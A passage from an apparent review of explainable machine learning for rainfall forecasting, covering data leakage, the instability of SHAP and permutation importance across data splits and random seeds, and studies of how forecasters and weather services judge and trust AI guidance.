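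The random split leaked weather from the day being forecast into the training data. Suppose it rained over most of Bangladesh on 12 July 1985. A random split puts about 80% of that day's records (roughly 28 of the 35 stations) in the training data and the rest in the test set. A decision tree can split the data by year, month and day until only a few days are left, learn that they were wet, and predict rain for the seven test stations. A forecaster on 11 July would have no records from 12 July. Logistic regression multiplies each calendar number by a fixed weight, so it cannot single out one date, and the random split did not help it.

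To measure how much the other stations reveal, Alve and colleagues gave a calendar-only gradient-boosting model those stations' average rainfall on the target day. On later years, this raised the model's AUC from 0.849 to 0.921 and its R² for the amount of rain from 0.08 to 0.37. Under the random split, it raised the AUC only from 0.867 to 0.916, because the model already had part of this information. Leakage also affected monthly totals. The calendar-only random forest's average error was 6.6 mm smaller than climatology's under a random split but 6.8 mm larger on later years.

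Alve and colleagues conclude that recent rain does not let a model look up the target day, because models with recent rain had similar AUCs under all three splits. Some leakage may remain, though, because these models also had the station code and year, and the random forest's lead over climatology was larger under the random split (0.036) than on later years (0.020).

### Inputs that help under one split and harm under another

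Alve and colleagues also retrained the gradient-boosting model without certain inputs and tested it on 2005–2014. They evaluated its forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none). A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 on a wet day and 0.49 on a dry one. The Brier skill score is the fractional reduction in the Brier score relative to climatology, so a value of 0.074 means 7.4% less squared error than climatology.

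| Inputs removed before retraining | Brier skill score |
|---|---|
| none | 0.074 |
| the past seven days of rain | 0.061 |
| usual rainfall for the station and date | 0.072 |
| time of year | 0.084 |
| station code and year | 0.091 |

Removing the station code and year from the inputs improved the forecasts. Refitting the reduced model five times on resampled data changed its score by about 0.001, so the improvement was much larger than the noise from refitting. For forecasts two days ahead, the model with all inputs was worse than climatology, while the reduced model had a skill of 0.020.

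Alve and colleagues suggest two reasons. The test years lie outside the training period, so a tree that divides the data by year applies patterns from the last training years to every later year. The station code also lets the model fit random quirks of each station, while the climatology inputs already contain the useful differences between stations.

These experiments measured skill and the effect of removing inputs. They did not include SHAP values or any other attribution, but some results can be predicted from how the models work. Under the random split, shuffling the dates between test cases would stop the calendar-only forest from using the date to look up the weather in its training data. Its error would rise sharply, so the date would get a high permutation importance. That score would be faithful, because the forest does use the date, but it would not help a forecaster predict tomorrow's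 weather.

On test days from later years, the permutation importance of the year would be exactly zero. A decision tree compares the year with thresholds from its training data, none of which can be later than 1999. Every test year is on the same side of every threshold, so shuffling the years between test days would not change any forecast. An interventional SHAP value could still be large if its background days came from the training period, because it would compare a forecast for 2010 with forecasts for the same recent rain in, say, the 1950s. The two methods could therefore disagree about the year, while retraining without it and the station code improves the forecasts.

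The importance of recent rain probably also depends on the season. A model that used recent rain as an input had a Brier skill score of 0.077 during the monsoon and 0.110 in October and November, when rain may come in spells of several days. An explanation of one fitted model could therefore change if the test cases came from a different part of the year.

Errors in the data can also make station and year look important. Some widely shared copies of the Bangladesh record replace missing days with zeros. In 506 station-months with fewer than 25 observed days, this produced an average total of 28.6 mm, compared with the usual 184.7 mm for those stations and months. A model trained on such a copy could reduce its error by learning when and where observations were missing. An attribution method would then assign importance to station and year, which a reader might mistake for a climate pattern.

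### Crop-yield models under six splits

Sweet, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Validation Strategy Impacts the Performance and Interpretation of Machine Learning Models*, directly measured how the split affects an explanation. They studied maize yield rather than rain, using yields simulated by LPJmL, which calculates crop growth from daily weather. They trained random forests to estimate how far each yield departed from its long-term trend. The 37 predictors were monthly rain, temperature and sunlight from three months before sowing until seven months after, plus seven summaries such as the number of unusually warm days. The training data covered 54 years and 30,034 grid points.

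Sweet and colleagues used cross-validation, which divides the data into parts called folds, then tests on each fold in turn after training on all the others. They formed 20 folds in six ways: at random, by consecutive years, by latitude, by clusters of nearby places, by clusters in both place and time, and by clusters of similar climate.

With random folds, the average R² was 0.82. After retraining on all the training data, the forest had an R² of 0.40 on six later years in two regions that were not in that data. With yields from a second crop simulation, R² fell similarly, from 0.62 to 0.25.

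They then computed permutation importance on each test fold and ranked the predictors. The rankings from random folds and climate clusters had a rank correlation of 0.71. Sunlight in the third month before sowing changed rank the most, from fifth of the 37 predictors with random folds to the bottom third with climate clusters. Sunlight in the third month after sowing ranked fifth with climate clusters.

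The crop simulation makes the second ranking more plausible, since sunlight acts on maize mainly while it is growing. Weather before sowing can still matter a little by changing the water and heat stored in the soil. Better evidence is that retraining without the three predictors for the third month before sowing slightly improved the estimates for the unseen years and regions. Running the crop simulation again with different sunlight before sowing would have been a more direct test.

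The forests hardly changed between the six methods. Each trained on about 95% of the data, and the importance scores that a random forest calculates internally, without test data, were almost identical. The rankings changed mainly because the test cases differed. With random folds, a test case usually has neighbours from the same year in the training data, so a predictor can look useful because it helps match the test case to similar training cases. With climate clusters, the forest must predict yield under conditions unlike those in its training data. Sweet and colleagues suggest that only predictors with a more general relationship to yield remain useful there.

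Shuffling a predictor within a cluster of similar climates creates fewer impossible combinations, such as frost days in a season that never came near freezing. To test whether this explained the difference, they kept the random folds but took the replacement values from within clusters. The importance scores stayed close to the original ones, so impossible combinations were probably not the main reason.

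Splitting by consecutive years gave a lower estimate of skill than random folds but almost the same ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.99. Sweet and colleagues think this is because the climate differs little from year to year, so later years still resemble those used to train the forest. A chronological split can therefore prevent an inflated skill score but leave a misleading ranking unchanged. This matters for rainfall because many careful studies split only by time.

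The choice of folds also affected which predictors were selected. A procedure that added predictors one at a time first chose rain in the third month after sowing when it used random folds, but sunlight in the second month after sowing when it used climate clusters. The models built with climate clusters did better on unseen years and regions (a median R² of 0.42, compared with 0.37 for random folds). Sweet and colleagues tested only random forests and permutation importance, so these effects could be larger or smaller for neural networks or SHAP.

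Importance scores varied least between folds when the folds were random, and that low variation could easily be mistaken for certainty. Ledingham, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Post-Wildfire Debris-Flow Prediction*, used 50 random splits for a problem closer to rainfall, predicting whether a storm will cause a debris flow on burned slopes in the western United States. The intensity of short bursts of rain and the storm's total rain ranked highest by SHAP across the models they explained.

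Those rankings make physical sense, and repeating the split makes them less dependent on any one division of the data. But the 1,550 observations came from only 244 storms, and the splits balanced the share of debris flows without keeping observations from the same storm together. Most test cases therefore probably came from storms that also appeared in the training data. Agreement across such splits is weak evidence that a ranking will hold for a new storm. The order among the rain predictors is also doubtful, because peak intensities over 15, 30 and 60 minutes had rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97.

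### Reversal rates on medical data

Caraker and colleagues used their breast-tumour data to compare how often retraining different types of model reverses the order of two predictors. They counted a pair as unstable if its order differed in more than 10% of comparisons. By this measure, 87% of pairs were unstable for a neural network and 37% for boosted trees.

Repeated SHAP runs on one fixed network made only 11% of pairs unstable, so noise in SHAP cannot explain most of the neural network's result. The average reversal rate was 28% between networks and 3% between repeated SHAP runs. For a tumour's perimeter and area, the rate was 40% between networks and zero between repeated runs on the same network.

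Each new seed also produced a new split, so the 87% and 37% don't isolate the effect of the random seed. When Caraker and colleagues retrained the boosted trees with a fixed split, the share of unstable pairs fell from 37% to 23%. They attribute the difference to the changing test cases. But fixing the split also fixed the training data, so changes in the training patients may explain some of the difference. The neural network's 87% may also include an effect of the split.

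Permutation importance was less stable than SHAP for the boosted trees. In the same experiment, 91% of pairs were unstable under permutation importance and 41% under SHAP. Nearly all the pairs that were unstable under SHAP were also unstable under permutation importance. This suggests that overlapping measurements caused much of the instability and that shuffling added noise. Many rainfall studies, including both papers on the Indian cities, rank predictors by permutation importance.

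These rates should not be applied directly to rain. The tumour dataset is small and its measurements overlap heavily, while a rainfall record may have thousands of days and fewer predictors. But rain is much harder to predict than a tumour diagnosis, and noise in the target makes coefficients less certain.

There is less evidence on built-in weights. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) compared text classifiers trained with different seeds and found that both their attention weights and their gradient explanations varied. Both varied in much the same pattern across datasets, so attention weights were not clearly more reproducible than gradient explanations. A training method that averages the network's parameters made the gradient explanations more consistent.

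Explanations do not always vary this much. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides images into regions, ranks them by attribution score, and measures how the rankings from different classifiers correlate. These correlations were stable when the classifiers were retrained with other seeds. A summary over regions can be reproducible even if individual pixel scores are not.

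### Repeated SHAP runs on a fixed model

Hwang and colleagues studied the explainer's sampling in more detail, using data on income, credit and diabetes. They used one seed for training and another for choosing the 100 background cases, and varied each while holding the other fixed. Each set of five runs gave ten pairs of explanations per person. The second seed did not fully control which subsets of predictors SHAP sampled, so their figures for the explainer may include some of that randomness.

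The explanations looked more unstable on some measures than on others. Hwang and colleagues compared the overall distance between two sets of scores with the distance between randomly generated sets. Almost no pair exceeded this reference. But for a transformer trained on a large loan dataset, 49% of pairs differed in their top three predictors by more than a similar reference for rankings.

The leading predictor kept first place in about 96–97% of runs on the two small datasets, but in only 70% on the large loan dataset. Choosing the background cases more carefully raised the loan dataset's figure to 80%.

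Uncertain predictions usually had less stable explanations than confident ones, but on the loan data the reverse was true for several types of model. If the same is true of rainfall models, a forecaster could not assume that an explanation is reliable just because the network gives a 95% chance of rain.

### Networks trained on artificial climate data

Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025), in *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*, came closest to running a seed test on a climate network. They used Mamalakis and colleagues' additive benchmark, in which every input's contribution is known. The inputs were artificial sea-surface temperature maps with 460 ocean cells and correlations that imitated those in real observations.

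They made nine versions of the data by strengthening these correlations in steps, and generated datasets of 1,000 to 1,000,000 maps for each version. For each combination of version and dataset size, they trained ten networks that differed only in their starting weights, 360 in total. They then computed attributions for each network on the same maps and measured how well the attributions agreed with one another and with the known contributions.

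With 1,000 training maps, stronger correlation at first increased the average agreement, perhaps because it made the task easier. But agreement also varied much more between maps, with the networks giving similar explanations for some and very different ones for others. With a million maps, the explanations agreed almost perfectly with one another and with the known contributions, however strong the correlation. Rainfall records are closer to the smaller size. Twenty monsoon seasons of 122 days contain 2,440 daily maps, and successive days are not independent.

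Krell and colleagues also altered the inputs to test whether the attributions still described each network. Stronger correlation did not make the attributions clearly less faithful, so the researchers conclude that the networks had learned different functions. This fits the Rashomon explanation, in which each attribution can correctly describe its own network.

Networks that agreed with one another also tended to be closer to the known contributions. Krell and colleagues therefore suggest treating disagreement between retrained networks as a warning when the true contributions are unknown. However, their artificial target contained no noise. Networks trained on one real rainfall record all learn from the same noise, so agreement between them may be less reassuring.

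They also repeated KernelSHAP with different numbers of network evaluations. Its scores varied from run to run with 1,000 or 5,000 evaluations but were stable with 10,000. Treating blocks of neighbouring cells as single inputs made the explanations of different networks much more alike. But the size of the blocks matters. In an earlier study of a network that forecasts coastal fog, Krell and colleagues found that explanations at different scales could describe the same model in opposite ways.

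Studies of large weather networks use several random seeds to check whether explanations are faithful, a test proposed by Adebayo and colleagues. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) compares explanations of a GraphCast-like network with those of five copies that have random weights, and *GeoXplain* (2026) does the same for Aurora. Because these copies are untrained, they cannot show how much explanations differ between equally accurate networks. Repeatedly training a global weather model would be expensive, but many rainfall networks are small enough to train several times.

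Some papers report "stability" without retraining the model. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) makes tiny changes to the input of one fixed model and measures how much the explanation changes. A method can do well on this test even if its explanations change completely when the model is retrained.

### A test that separates the sources of change

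An experiment on a rainfall network could measure all four sources of change separately. With the monsoon seasons of 1998–2020 that Ghosh and colleagues used, it could work as follows:

1. *Fix the cases.* Set aside the seasons of 2018–2020 and explain the same days every time, with the same baseline or pool of background days. No network may train on these seasons.
2. *Change the training data in blocks.* Divide the other 20 seasons at random into two halves of ten, and train separate networks on each half (keeping a few of its seasons for validation). Repeat this with other random halves.
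3. *Change the seed.* Train five networks on each half, with the same data but different seeds.
4. *Repeat the explanation.* Run the explainer three times on each network, with new random samples each time.

Three random divisions of the seasons into halves would require 30 networks and 90 explanations. Keeping each season entirely in one half prevents neighbouring days from appearing in both, and it ensures that overlapping data cannot make the two halves' explanations look more alike than they should.

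To find out how much each source contributes, we can calculate three variances of the difference between the average scores of humidity and cloud cover, in millimetres. The first is the variance over the three explainer runs on one network, averaged over all networks. For the second, we average the three runs for each network and calculate the variance between networks trained on the same half. For the third, we average the five networks for each half and take half the mean squared difference between paired halves, which estimates the variance between training samples.

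Suppose these three variances are 0.03, 0.09 and 0.178. Each of the last two still contains some noise from the earlier steps, which has to be subtracted:

explainer's sampling = 0.03
random seed = 0.09 − 0.03/3 = 0.08
training seasons = 0.178 − 0.09/5 = 0.16

In this invented example, the choice of seasons has the largest effect, and running SHAP for longer or averaging more seeds would not reduce it. A network trained on all 20 seasons would vary less than one trained on ten. Its variance would be about half as large if variance is inversely proportional to the number of seasons, as it is in a linear model.

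Three divisions give only a rough estimate of the last quantity. Ten would be better but would require 100 networks. The researchers should also compare every network's forecasts with climatology and persistence, because explanations may disagree just because some of the networks are poor.

The researchers can measure the effect of the cases without further training by explaining the same networks on another set of days, such as heavy-rain days only. Any change beyond the explainer's noise must come from the cases. Following Sweet and colleagues, they could also include weather unlike the training data. They could look for a real change in the climate by comparing networks trained on 1998–2007 with networks trained on 2008–2017. A difference much larger than those between random halves would suggest that the two decades differ by more than chance.

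### Measures of agreement

The experiment also needs a way to compare two explanations, and each of the usual measures can miss something important.

| Measure | What it compares | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| rank correlation | the order of all the predictors | whether a change is at the top or the bottom |
| overlap of top predictors | which predictors are in, say, the top three | the order within the top three, and everything below |
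| agreement in sign | whether each score raises or lowers the forecast | the size of the scores |
| distance between scores | the size of the changes | a new order among predictors with similar scores |

If two explanations rank eight predictors and differ only in the order of the top two, their rank correlation is 0.98 and their top three are the same. Agreement looks near-perfect by both measures, even though the leading predictor has changed. Swapping the seventh and eighth predictors instead gives the same results. Swapping the third and fourth also gives a rank correlation of 0.98, but the overlap of the top three falls to two out of three. If the third and fourth predictors had almost equal scores, this drop would exaggerate a trivial change.

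Overlap also depends on the number of predictors. Two random rankings of eight predictors share 38% of their top three on average, compared with only 5% for rankings of 57. An overlap of one in three is no better than chance with eight predictors but well above it with 57. Researchers should report the overlap expected by chance. They should also report the agreement between repeated explainer runs on one network, which shows how much disagreement the explainer alone produces.

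Agreement in sign is most useful for checking a physical claim, such as that more humidity raises the forecast. The Lorenz experiment showed that signs can easily agree by chance. Scores near zero can change sign for unimportant reasons, so it makes sense to leave them out. The measure does not suit permutation importance, which doesn't show the direction of an effect.

For these reasons, a single score for each input is not enough. Apicella and colleagues recommend reporting the spread of each score across models, or how often each input is among the highest-scoring ones. For example, a rainfall paper could report that past rain was among the top three inputs in 29 of 30 networks, humidity in 17 and cloud cover in 15. Readers would then see that the importance of past rain was reproducible but the order of humidity and cloud cover was not. Averages over all days can hide whether this also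 holds for floods, so the paper could report the same figures for heavy-rain days alone.

Maps need to be compared by averages over larger blocks as well as cell by cell. In a cell-by-cell comparison, a highlighted area that has moved by one cell counts as a serious disagreement. Adding the block averages shows whether the networks highlight different weather systems or only slightly different positions.

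The same experiment works for variable-selection weights. It usually doesn't need repeated explainer runs, because a fixed network with dropout off gives the same weights for the same input. Sign agreement does not apply, because all the weights are positive. A change in the order of the weights may reflect only their internal scale, so shuffling each predictor in both networks would help to show whether the networks use that predictor differently.

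## Forecasters, weather services and the use of explanations

A forecaster who has a few minutes to decide on a flood warning needs to know how much to rely on a particular forecast. Explanations might help, but researchers have rarely tested whether they do. Most of the evidence comes from interviews and surveys about what forecasters want, and much of it concerns hail and tornadoes rather than rain.

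### Three requests from Korean forecasters

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI-Based Interface System for Weather Forecasting Model*, designed explanations for a rainfall network built by South Korea's National Institute of Meteorological Sciences. The network takes seven radar images, ten minutes apart, along with the location and date. For each place it predicts little or no rain (under 1 mm per hour), light rain (1–10 mm) or heavy rain, one to six hours ahead. Over a year of meetings with the institute and outside experts, Kim and colleagues identified three requests:

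- *Performance by rainfall type.* Forecasters wanted to know whether the network makes systematic errors in particular kinds of weather, such as monsoon fronts or isolated thunderstorms.
- *Reasons for growth or decay.* They wanted to find the precursors of a developing rain cell, so that they could watch those places more closely.
- *Local confidence.* They wanted to know how reliable the forecast was at each place on the map.

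Only the request for reasons requires an attribution method. To show how the forecasting network performs on different types of rainfall, Kim and colleagues trained a second network to recognise five types, then displayed the forecasting network's past results for the recognised type. In forecasts one hour ahead, the forecasting network did best on cyclones that pass inland, but the labelled data contained only 24 cases of that type.

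They used calibration for local confidence. A calibrated network is right in 70% of the places where its confidence is 70%. Neural networks are often overconfident, and one remedy is to divide the scores for the three classes by a number T before the softmax turns them into probabilities. Scores of 3, 1 and 0 give the leading class a probability of 84%, but with T = 2 this drops to 63%. The order of the classes stays the same, so the predicted class does not change.

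Kim and colleagues trained a small network to set T for each pixel. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.029 to 0.010 one hour ahead and from 0.320 to 0.003 six hours ahead, though it was still 0.168 at four hours. These averages cover all pixels, so they don't show whether confidence matches accuracy for heavy rain, which usually covers few of them. The network's F1 score for heavy rain was 0.60 at one hour and 0.13 at six.

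### What the attribution maps showed

Kim and colleagues used a deletion test to compare several attribution methods for explaining growth and decay. They removed the highest-scoring parts of the input first and recorded how quickly the network's performance dropped. They chose Integrated Gradients because it produced the steepest drop. This is a reasonable test of faithfulness, although deleting parts of a radar image creates the same artificial gaps as occlusion.

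Experts then examined the maps for cases of extreme rain. Kim and colleagues chose cases in which the experts could look for a match with recognisable weather, so the results don't show how often the maps make sense. In one case, a monsoon front was moving in from the west and the highest scores lay along the edge of the radar's range. Kim and colleagues considered this an artefact, probably caused by rain arriving from beyond that range. But the map could still be faithful, because a network might well rely on the edge, where incoming rain first becomes visible.

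In another case, the map highlighted an area where moist air from two seas meets and rises along the Taebaek Mountains. This seemed to agree with the physics, but the network receives no wind, humidity or terrain data. It could have learned that rain tends to grow there without representing the rising air that causes it.

An average over 75 cases was more informative. It showed that the network mainly used radar data from within about 150 km, with a bias towards the west, where Korea's weather usually comes from. Rain moving at 60 km per hour covers that distance in two and a half hours, so Kim and colleagues suspect that the network's forecasts may be guesses at lead times of three hours or more. This warning is useful, but much of it was available without attribution. The network's design limits each output to inputs within about 200 km, which the same rain would cross in 3.3 hours. The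 F1 score for heavy rain had also already dropped to 0.33 at three hours.

Four forecasters from the national weather service then compared three versions of the display. They trusted the two versions with explanations more than the one with forecasts alone. However, they found the attribution maps hard to understand. They also doubted they would use either the maps or the confidence display at work, because they often have to decide quickly.

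Kim and colleagues conclude that the explanations increased trust and "decision utility", but the forecasters made no decisions in the survey. In a more direct test, forecasters would have issued warnings with and without the maps, and the researchers would have compared those warnings with the rain that fell. This would also have shown whether the maps increased trust in good forecasts more than in bad ones, which matters because more trust in a bad forecast does harm. Kim and colleagues did not retrain the network, so the maps may describe only one version of it.

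### Interviews with US forecasters

Cains, Wirz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring NWS Forecasters' Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness*, interviewed 16 forecasters from the US National Weather Service, who had a median of 16 years' experience there. Each examined one unfamiliar prototype, either a convolutional network that predicts storm type (nine forecasters) or a random forest that predicts large hail (seven). Each forecaster rated their prototype's trustworthiness from 0 to 10, read information on six of its features, and rated it again.

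Information about how well past forecasts matched observations (verification) increased trust for 14 of the 16. The other two wanted more information to interpret the statistics. Details of the technique increased trust for 13, and information about the developers increased it for 11. Because almost everything increased trust, it is hard to tell from these counts what matters most.

Ratings ranged from 2 to 8 at the start and from 3.5 to 9 at the end, but the higher ratings did not mean that the forecasters were ready to use the prototypes. One forecaster whose rating rose from 2 to 8 still wanted personal experience with the hail model before trusting it further. Cains and colleagues describe trust as developing over three overlapping phases: a first look, further study outside their forecasting work, and experience with real weather. Forecasters gradually build what one called a "catalog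 or library" of which model does better in which situation.

In a survey before the interviews, the forecasters rated a list of features as essential, useful or unnecessary, once for training and once for operational use. In both settings, at least half considered it essential to know how the guidance verifies, how it compares with other guidance, and when it tends to fail. They also wanted to know the input variables and to look up the values behind a forecast. Fewer than half in either setting considered it essential to know which information was most important to the model's output, for example through variable rankings or attribution heatmaps.

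All 16 forecasters still thought it essential or useful, during training, to know why a model works or fails. One noticed that the storm network had placed a supercell, a rotating thunderstorm, behind the main line of storms, and wanted to check the inputs to find out why. An attribution could help with a surprising forecast like this by identifying the input responsible. Another forecaster wanted to learn before the storm season how the model derives its probabilities, but not necessarily on the day of a severe storm.

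*National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters' Perceptions of AI/ML* (Wirz, Demuth and colleagues, 2024) combined these interviews with 13 more about coastal fog. Most forecasters were at least tentatively open to machine learning. Some were excited by it, while others cared little about how developers had built a product and more about how well it verified. *Understanding and Evaluating Trust in AI Forecasts* (McGovern, 2025) summarizes their concerns, which included rare events missing from the training data, over-reliance on models outside the conditions they were designed for, and models too opaque for some forecasters to use with confidence. The interviews ended in July 2023, so opinions may have changed as neural models have improved.

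The opacity of machine-learning models may matter less than developers often assume. In *An Assessment of How Domain Experts Evaluate Machine Learning in Operational Meteorology*, Harrison, McGovern and colleagues (2025) surveyed people attending a US forecasting experiment in 2021, a sample of 133 forecasters, researchers and students according to McGovern. Respondents judged machine-learning products much as they judged other products. But forecasters, researchers and academics differed in what they thought determined a product's success, so a researcher's idea of a helpful explanation may not match a forecaster's.

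### Explanations during live forecasting

One experiment, reported in *Exploring the Usefulness of Machine Learning Severe Weather Guidance* (Flora, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), did measure forecasts. Each day during five weeks of real weather in 2022, participants were randomly divided into two groups, each with two National Weather Service forecasters and four to six others, many of them researchers. Both groups used an experimental storm model to issue one-hour forecasts of tornadoes, hail and damaging wind, but one group also had machine-learning probabilities and graphics intended to explain them.

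The group with machine learning produced better forecasts of all three hazards on several measures, but its members were not significantly more confident than the other group and reported looking at more products. Participants had mixed opinions of the explanation graphics, which helped them understand how inputs related to outputs but added to their workload. The same group received both the probabilities and the graphics, so the experiment can't show whether the graphics improved the forecasts.

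The graphics also depended little on the particular forecast. When a participant clicked on a storm, the display showed where the values of five predictors lay among those of past storms that had produced, for example, large hail. Flora and colleagues used the same five predictors for every storm and for both model types. If one model gave a storm a 10% chance of hail and the other gave it 60%, the graphic would have been the same. It showed how closely a storm resembled earlier severe ones, which may be useful to a busy forecaster, but not how either model reached its probability.

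Forecasters' opinions of a model can also differ from its measured skill. In a 2024 experiment that McGovern describes, participants compared seven-day forecasts from three neural models with those of the GFS, the main US global physical model. They rated the GFS best on 11 of 20 days and GraphCast, the highest-rated neural model, best on 4. They rated the GFS best more often than it scored best on objective measures, probably because its maps had more realistic detail.

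### Public confidence

The Met Office news release *UK public confidence in AI weather forecasts lags behind existing methods* describes a survey of over 6,000 UK adults, which measured the public's trust rather than forecasters'. About 80% would be confident making decisions with forecasts from physics-based models, compared with about 40% for possible AI forecasts. TechRadar's *Met Office finds most of us still won't trust an AI weather forecast* (2026) reports that 30% were "very confident" in established methods and 11% in machine learning. It also gives totals of 87.7% and 49.4%, which are higher than the Met Office's rounded figures and may come from a different question.

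Many respondents were judging something they had never knowingly used. The Met Office's companion article, *Confidence gap presents a potential challenge for AI weather forecasts*, adds that about a fifth did not know how accurate AI forecasts would be, while fewer than 1% were unsure about physics-based ones. The survey's lead author, Edward Pope, calls this "rational scepticism" in the absence of direct evidence. The low figures are therefore not evidence that neural forecasts are unreliable, or that adding attribution maps would make people trust them more.

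### Approval by weather services and the law

Before the Met Office changes its forecasting system, it runs the new version alongside the existing one and compares the results. It has long used machine learning in forecasting, but its operational output does not yet include forecasts from AI models alone. It is exploring ways to blend AI and physical models. Its chief AI officer, Kirstine Dale, told Tech Monitor that decades of experience in testing and validating models will allow the Met Office to trust the results.

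The Met Office's *Informatics Lab* page lists explainable and interpretable AI among its research themes, but the Met Office describes approval in terms of testing and verification, with no requirement for an explanation. Other services may do this differently. In the United States, where forecasters already use machine-learning guidance for severe storms, McGovern outlines a proposed process in which forecasters and developers agree at the start on what a new product must do. Forecasters could make an explanation one of those requirements, though the interviews suggest that many would ask for a list of known failures before an explanation.

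Higgs and colleagues, who work partly at the Met Office, write that the EU AI Act also encourages the use of explanation methods, because it imposes transparency obligations on high-risk AI systems. They do not show that weather forecasting counts as high-risk, so they do not establish that the Act obliges a weather service to explain a rainfall network. A weather service can also provide transparency without attribution, for example by publishing a model's training data, test results and known limits.

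### Skill or explanation as grounds for trust

Some forecasters and weather services would accept a model on its record alone. One forecaster whom Cains and colleagues interviewed would adopt a model that performs well without needing to know how it produces its output. Forecasters already treat physical models in much the same way. Higgs and colleagues accept that any sufficiently complex model, including a physical one, is arguably opaque. Few users could trace a forecast of 40 mm back through a physical model's equations.

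A good record has to show that the model is well calibrated and that it distinguishes wet days from dry ones better than climatology does. Calibration alone is not enough. A forecast that gave every station in Bangladesh a 31% chance of rain every day would be well calibrated, since 31% of station-days were wet, but it would never help anyone decide when to act.

Others argue that no record can be complete. *Using Machine Learning to Calibrate Storm-Scale Probabilistic Guidance of Severe Weather Hazards* (2020) calls thorough verification of a complex automated system nearly impossible, because nobody can list every way it might fail, and concludes that forecasters need to know the "why" of a prediction. If a network fails in a weather situation that occurs on average once every ten years, a one-year trial has about a 90% chance of missing it, and a ten-year trial has a 37% chance. Physical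 models have the same problem, but their equations for air motion still apply in unfamiliar weather, though their approximations for clouds may not.

*Artificial Intelligence for Prediction of Climate Extremes* (2023) likewise calls skill "insufficient" without an understanding of where it comes from, and recommends methods that focus on causes instead of associations. It attributes the lack of trust in AI forecasts to unexplained sources of predictability, exaggerated claims of skill, and data processing that others cannot reproduce. Better tests and published code would address the last two problems without any explanation of the model.

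There is a strong case for judging networks on more than forecast skill, especially since the Lorenz network's sensitivities were least accurate where its forecasts were best. But attributions for past forecasts describe how a network responded to past weather, so, like the verification record, they don't show how it would behave in unfamiliar conditions. Testing that requires creating such conditions, as Zheng and colleagues did when they added rain to simulated storms.

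Explanations can help a weather service choose which tests to run. If attributions show that a network relies heavily on one satellite channel, the service can remove that channel and measure how much worse the forecasts become. It might then prepare a backup network for days when the satellite fails. The measured loss of skill would justify that decision, but the service might not have thought to measure it without the attribution.

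### What a stable explanation adds

An explanation can stay the same across splits and still be wrong about what will work in practice. Every random split of the Bangladesh record would let the calendar-only forest look up the target day's weather, so the rankings from ten splits could match because all ten share the same leak.

A model with unstable explanations can also forecast reliably, as in the linear example with humidity and cloud cover. A service that rejected models for unstable rankings would reject many that use overlapping predictors, as most rainfall models do.

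Stability is more useful when a service retrains its network, for example every year. Forecasters who have learned that the network responds strongly to moisture need to know whether this is still true of the new version. A ranking of inputs that has stayed the same through many retrainings is more likely to stay the same through the next one. However, forecasters mainly keep track of when a model does well, and a new version could have the same ranking but miss different storms. Running both versions on the same past storms would show directly whether it does.

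### Choosing between two heavy-rain models

Suppose a weather service has to choose between two models, A and B, that give the probability of heavy rain the next day. Both have a Brier skill score of 0.15 on later years. The service retrains each model 20 times on different sets of seasons. Past rain is the top-ranked input in 19 versions of A. In B, humidity ranks first in 11 versions and cloud cover in 9. The more consistent ranking may make A more appealing to the service.

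The service should first find out why B's ranking changes. Suppose humidity and cloud cover always rank first when scored as a group, and the 20 versions give probabilities within three percentage points of one another on most days. Then the versions differ mainly in how they divide credit between overlapping predictors, which is no reason to reject B. If the versions' probabilities for the same storm ranged from 20% to 70%, the service should hesitate, but it could see this from the forecasts alone.

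A's consistent ranking also needs checking. Suppose the rain gauges record totals from 9 am to 9 am, but the service issues its forecast at 6 am. If the archive pairs each forecast with the complete total, A would have been using three hours of rain that a forecaster would not yet have. All 20 versions would have this advantage, whatever the split. If A's skill dropped to 0.08 when the service used only the rain up to 6 am, B would be the better model despite its changing rankings.

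Now suppose that A passes this check. Its reliance on past rain suggests another weakness, because yesterday's rain gives little warning of a flood that begins after dry weather. The service can divide the 40 heavy-rain days in its test years accordingly. These invented counts assume that both models give the same number of false alarms on each kind of day:

| Heavy-rain days | Detected by A | Detected by B |
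|---|---|---|
| after a wet day (25) | 21 | 15 |
| after a dry day (15) | 3 | 9 |
| all (40) | 24 | 24 |

The models are equally good overall, but B is better for warning people about a new flood and A is better for predicting whether heavy rain will continue. Fifteen days is a small sample, so the service should look for more cases in earlier years that neither model trained on. This table is also close to what the Korean forecasters asked for first, which was performance by type of rainfall, and they could use it without understanding an attribution map.

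The service might also run both models. *Using Machine Learning to Calibrate Storm-Scale Probabilistic Guidance* found that its models were similarly skilful overall but over- or under-predicted in different situations, and suggested that a weighted average could be the best forecast. If the service can run only one model, and A and B perform equally well on every test that matters to it, the consistent ranking is a modest reason to choose A. Forecasters could learn in their training that A relies on recent rain, and this would probably still be true after the next retraining.
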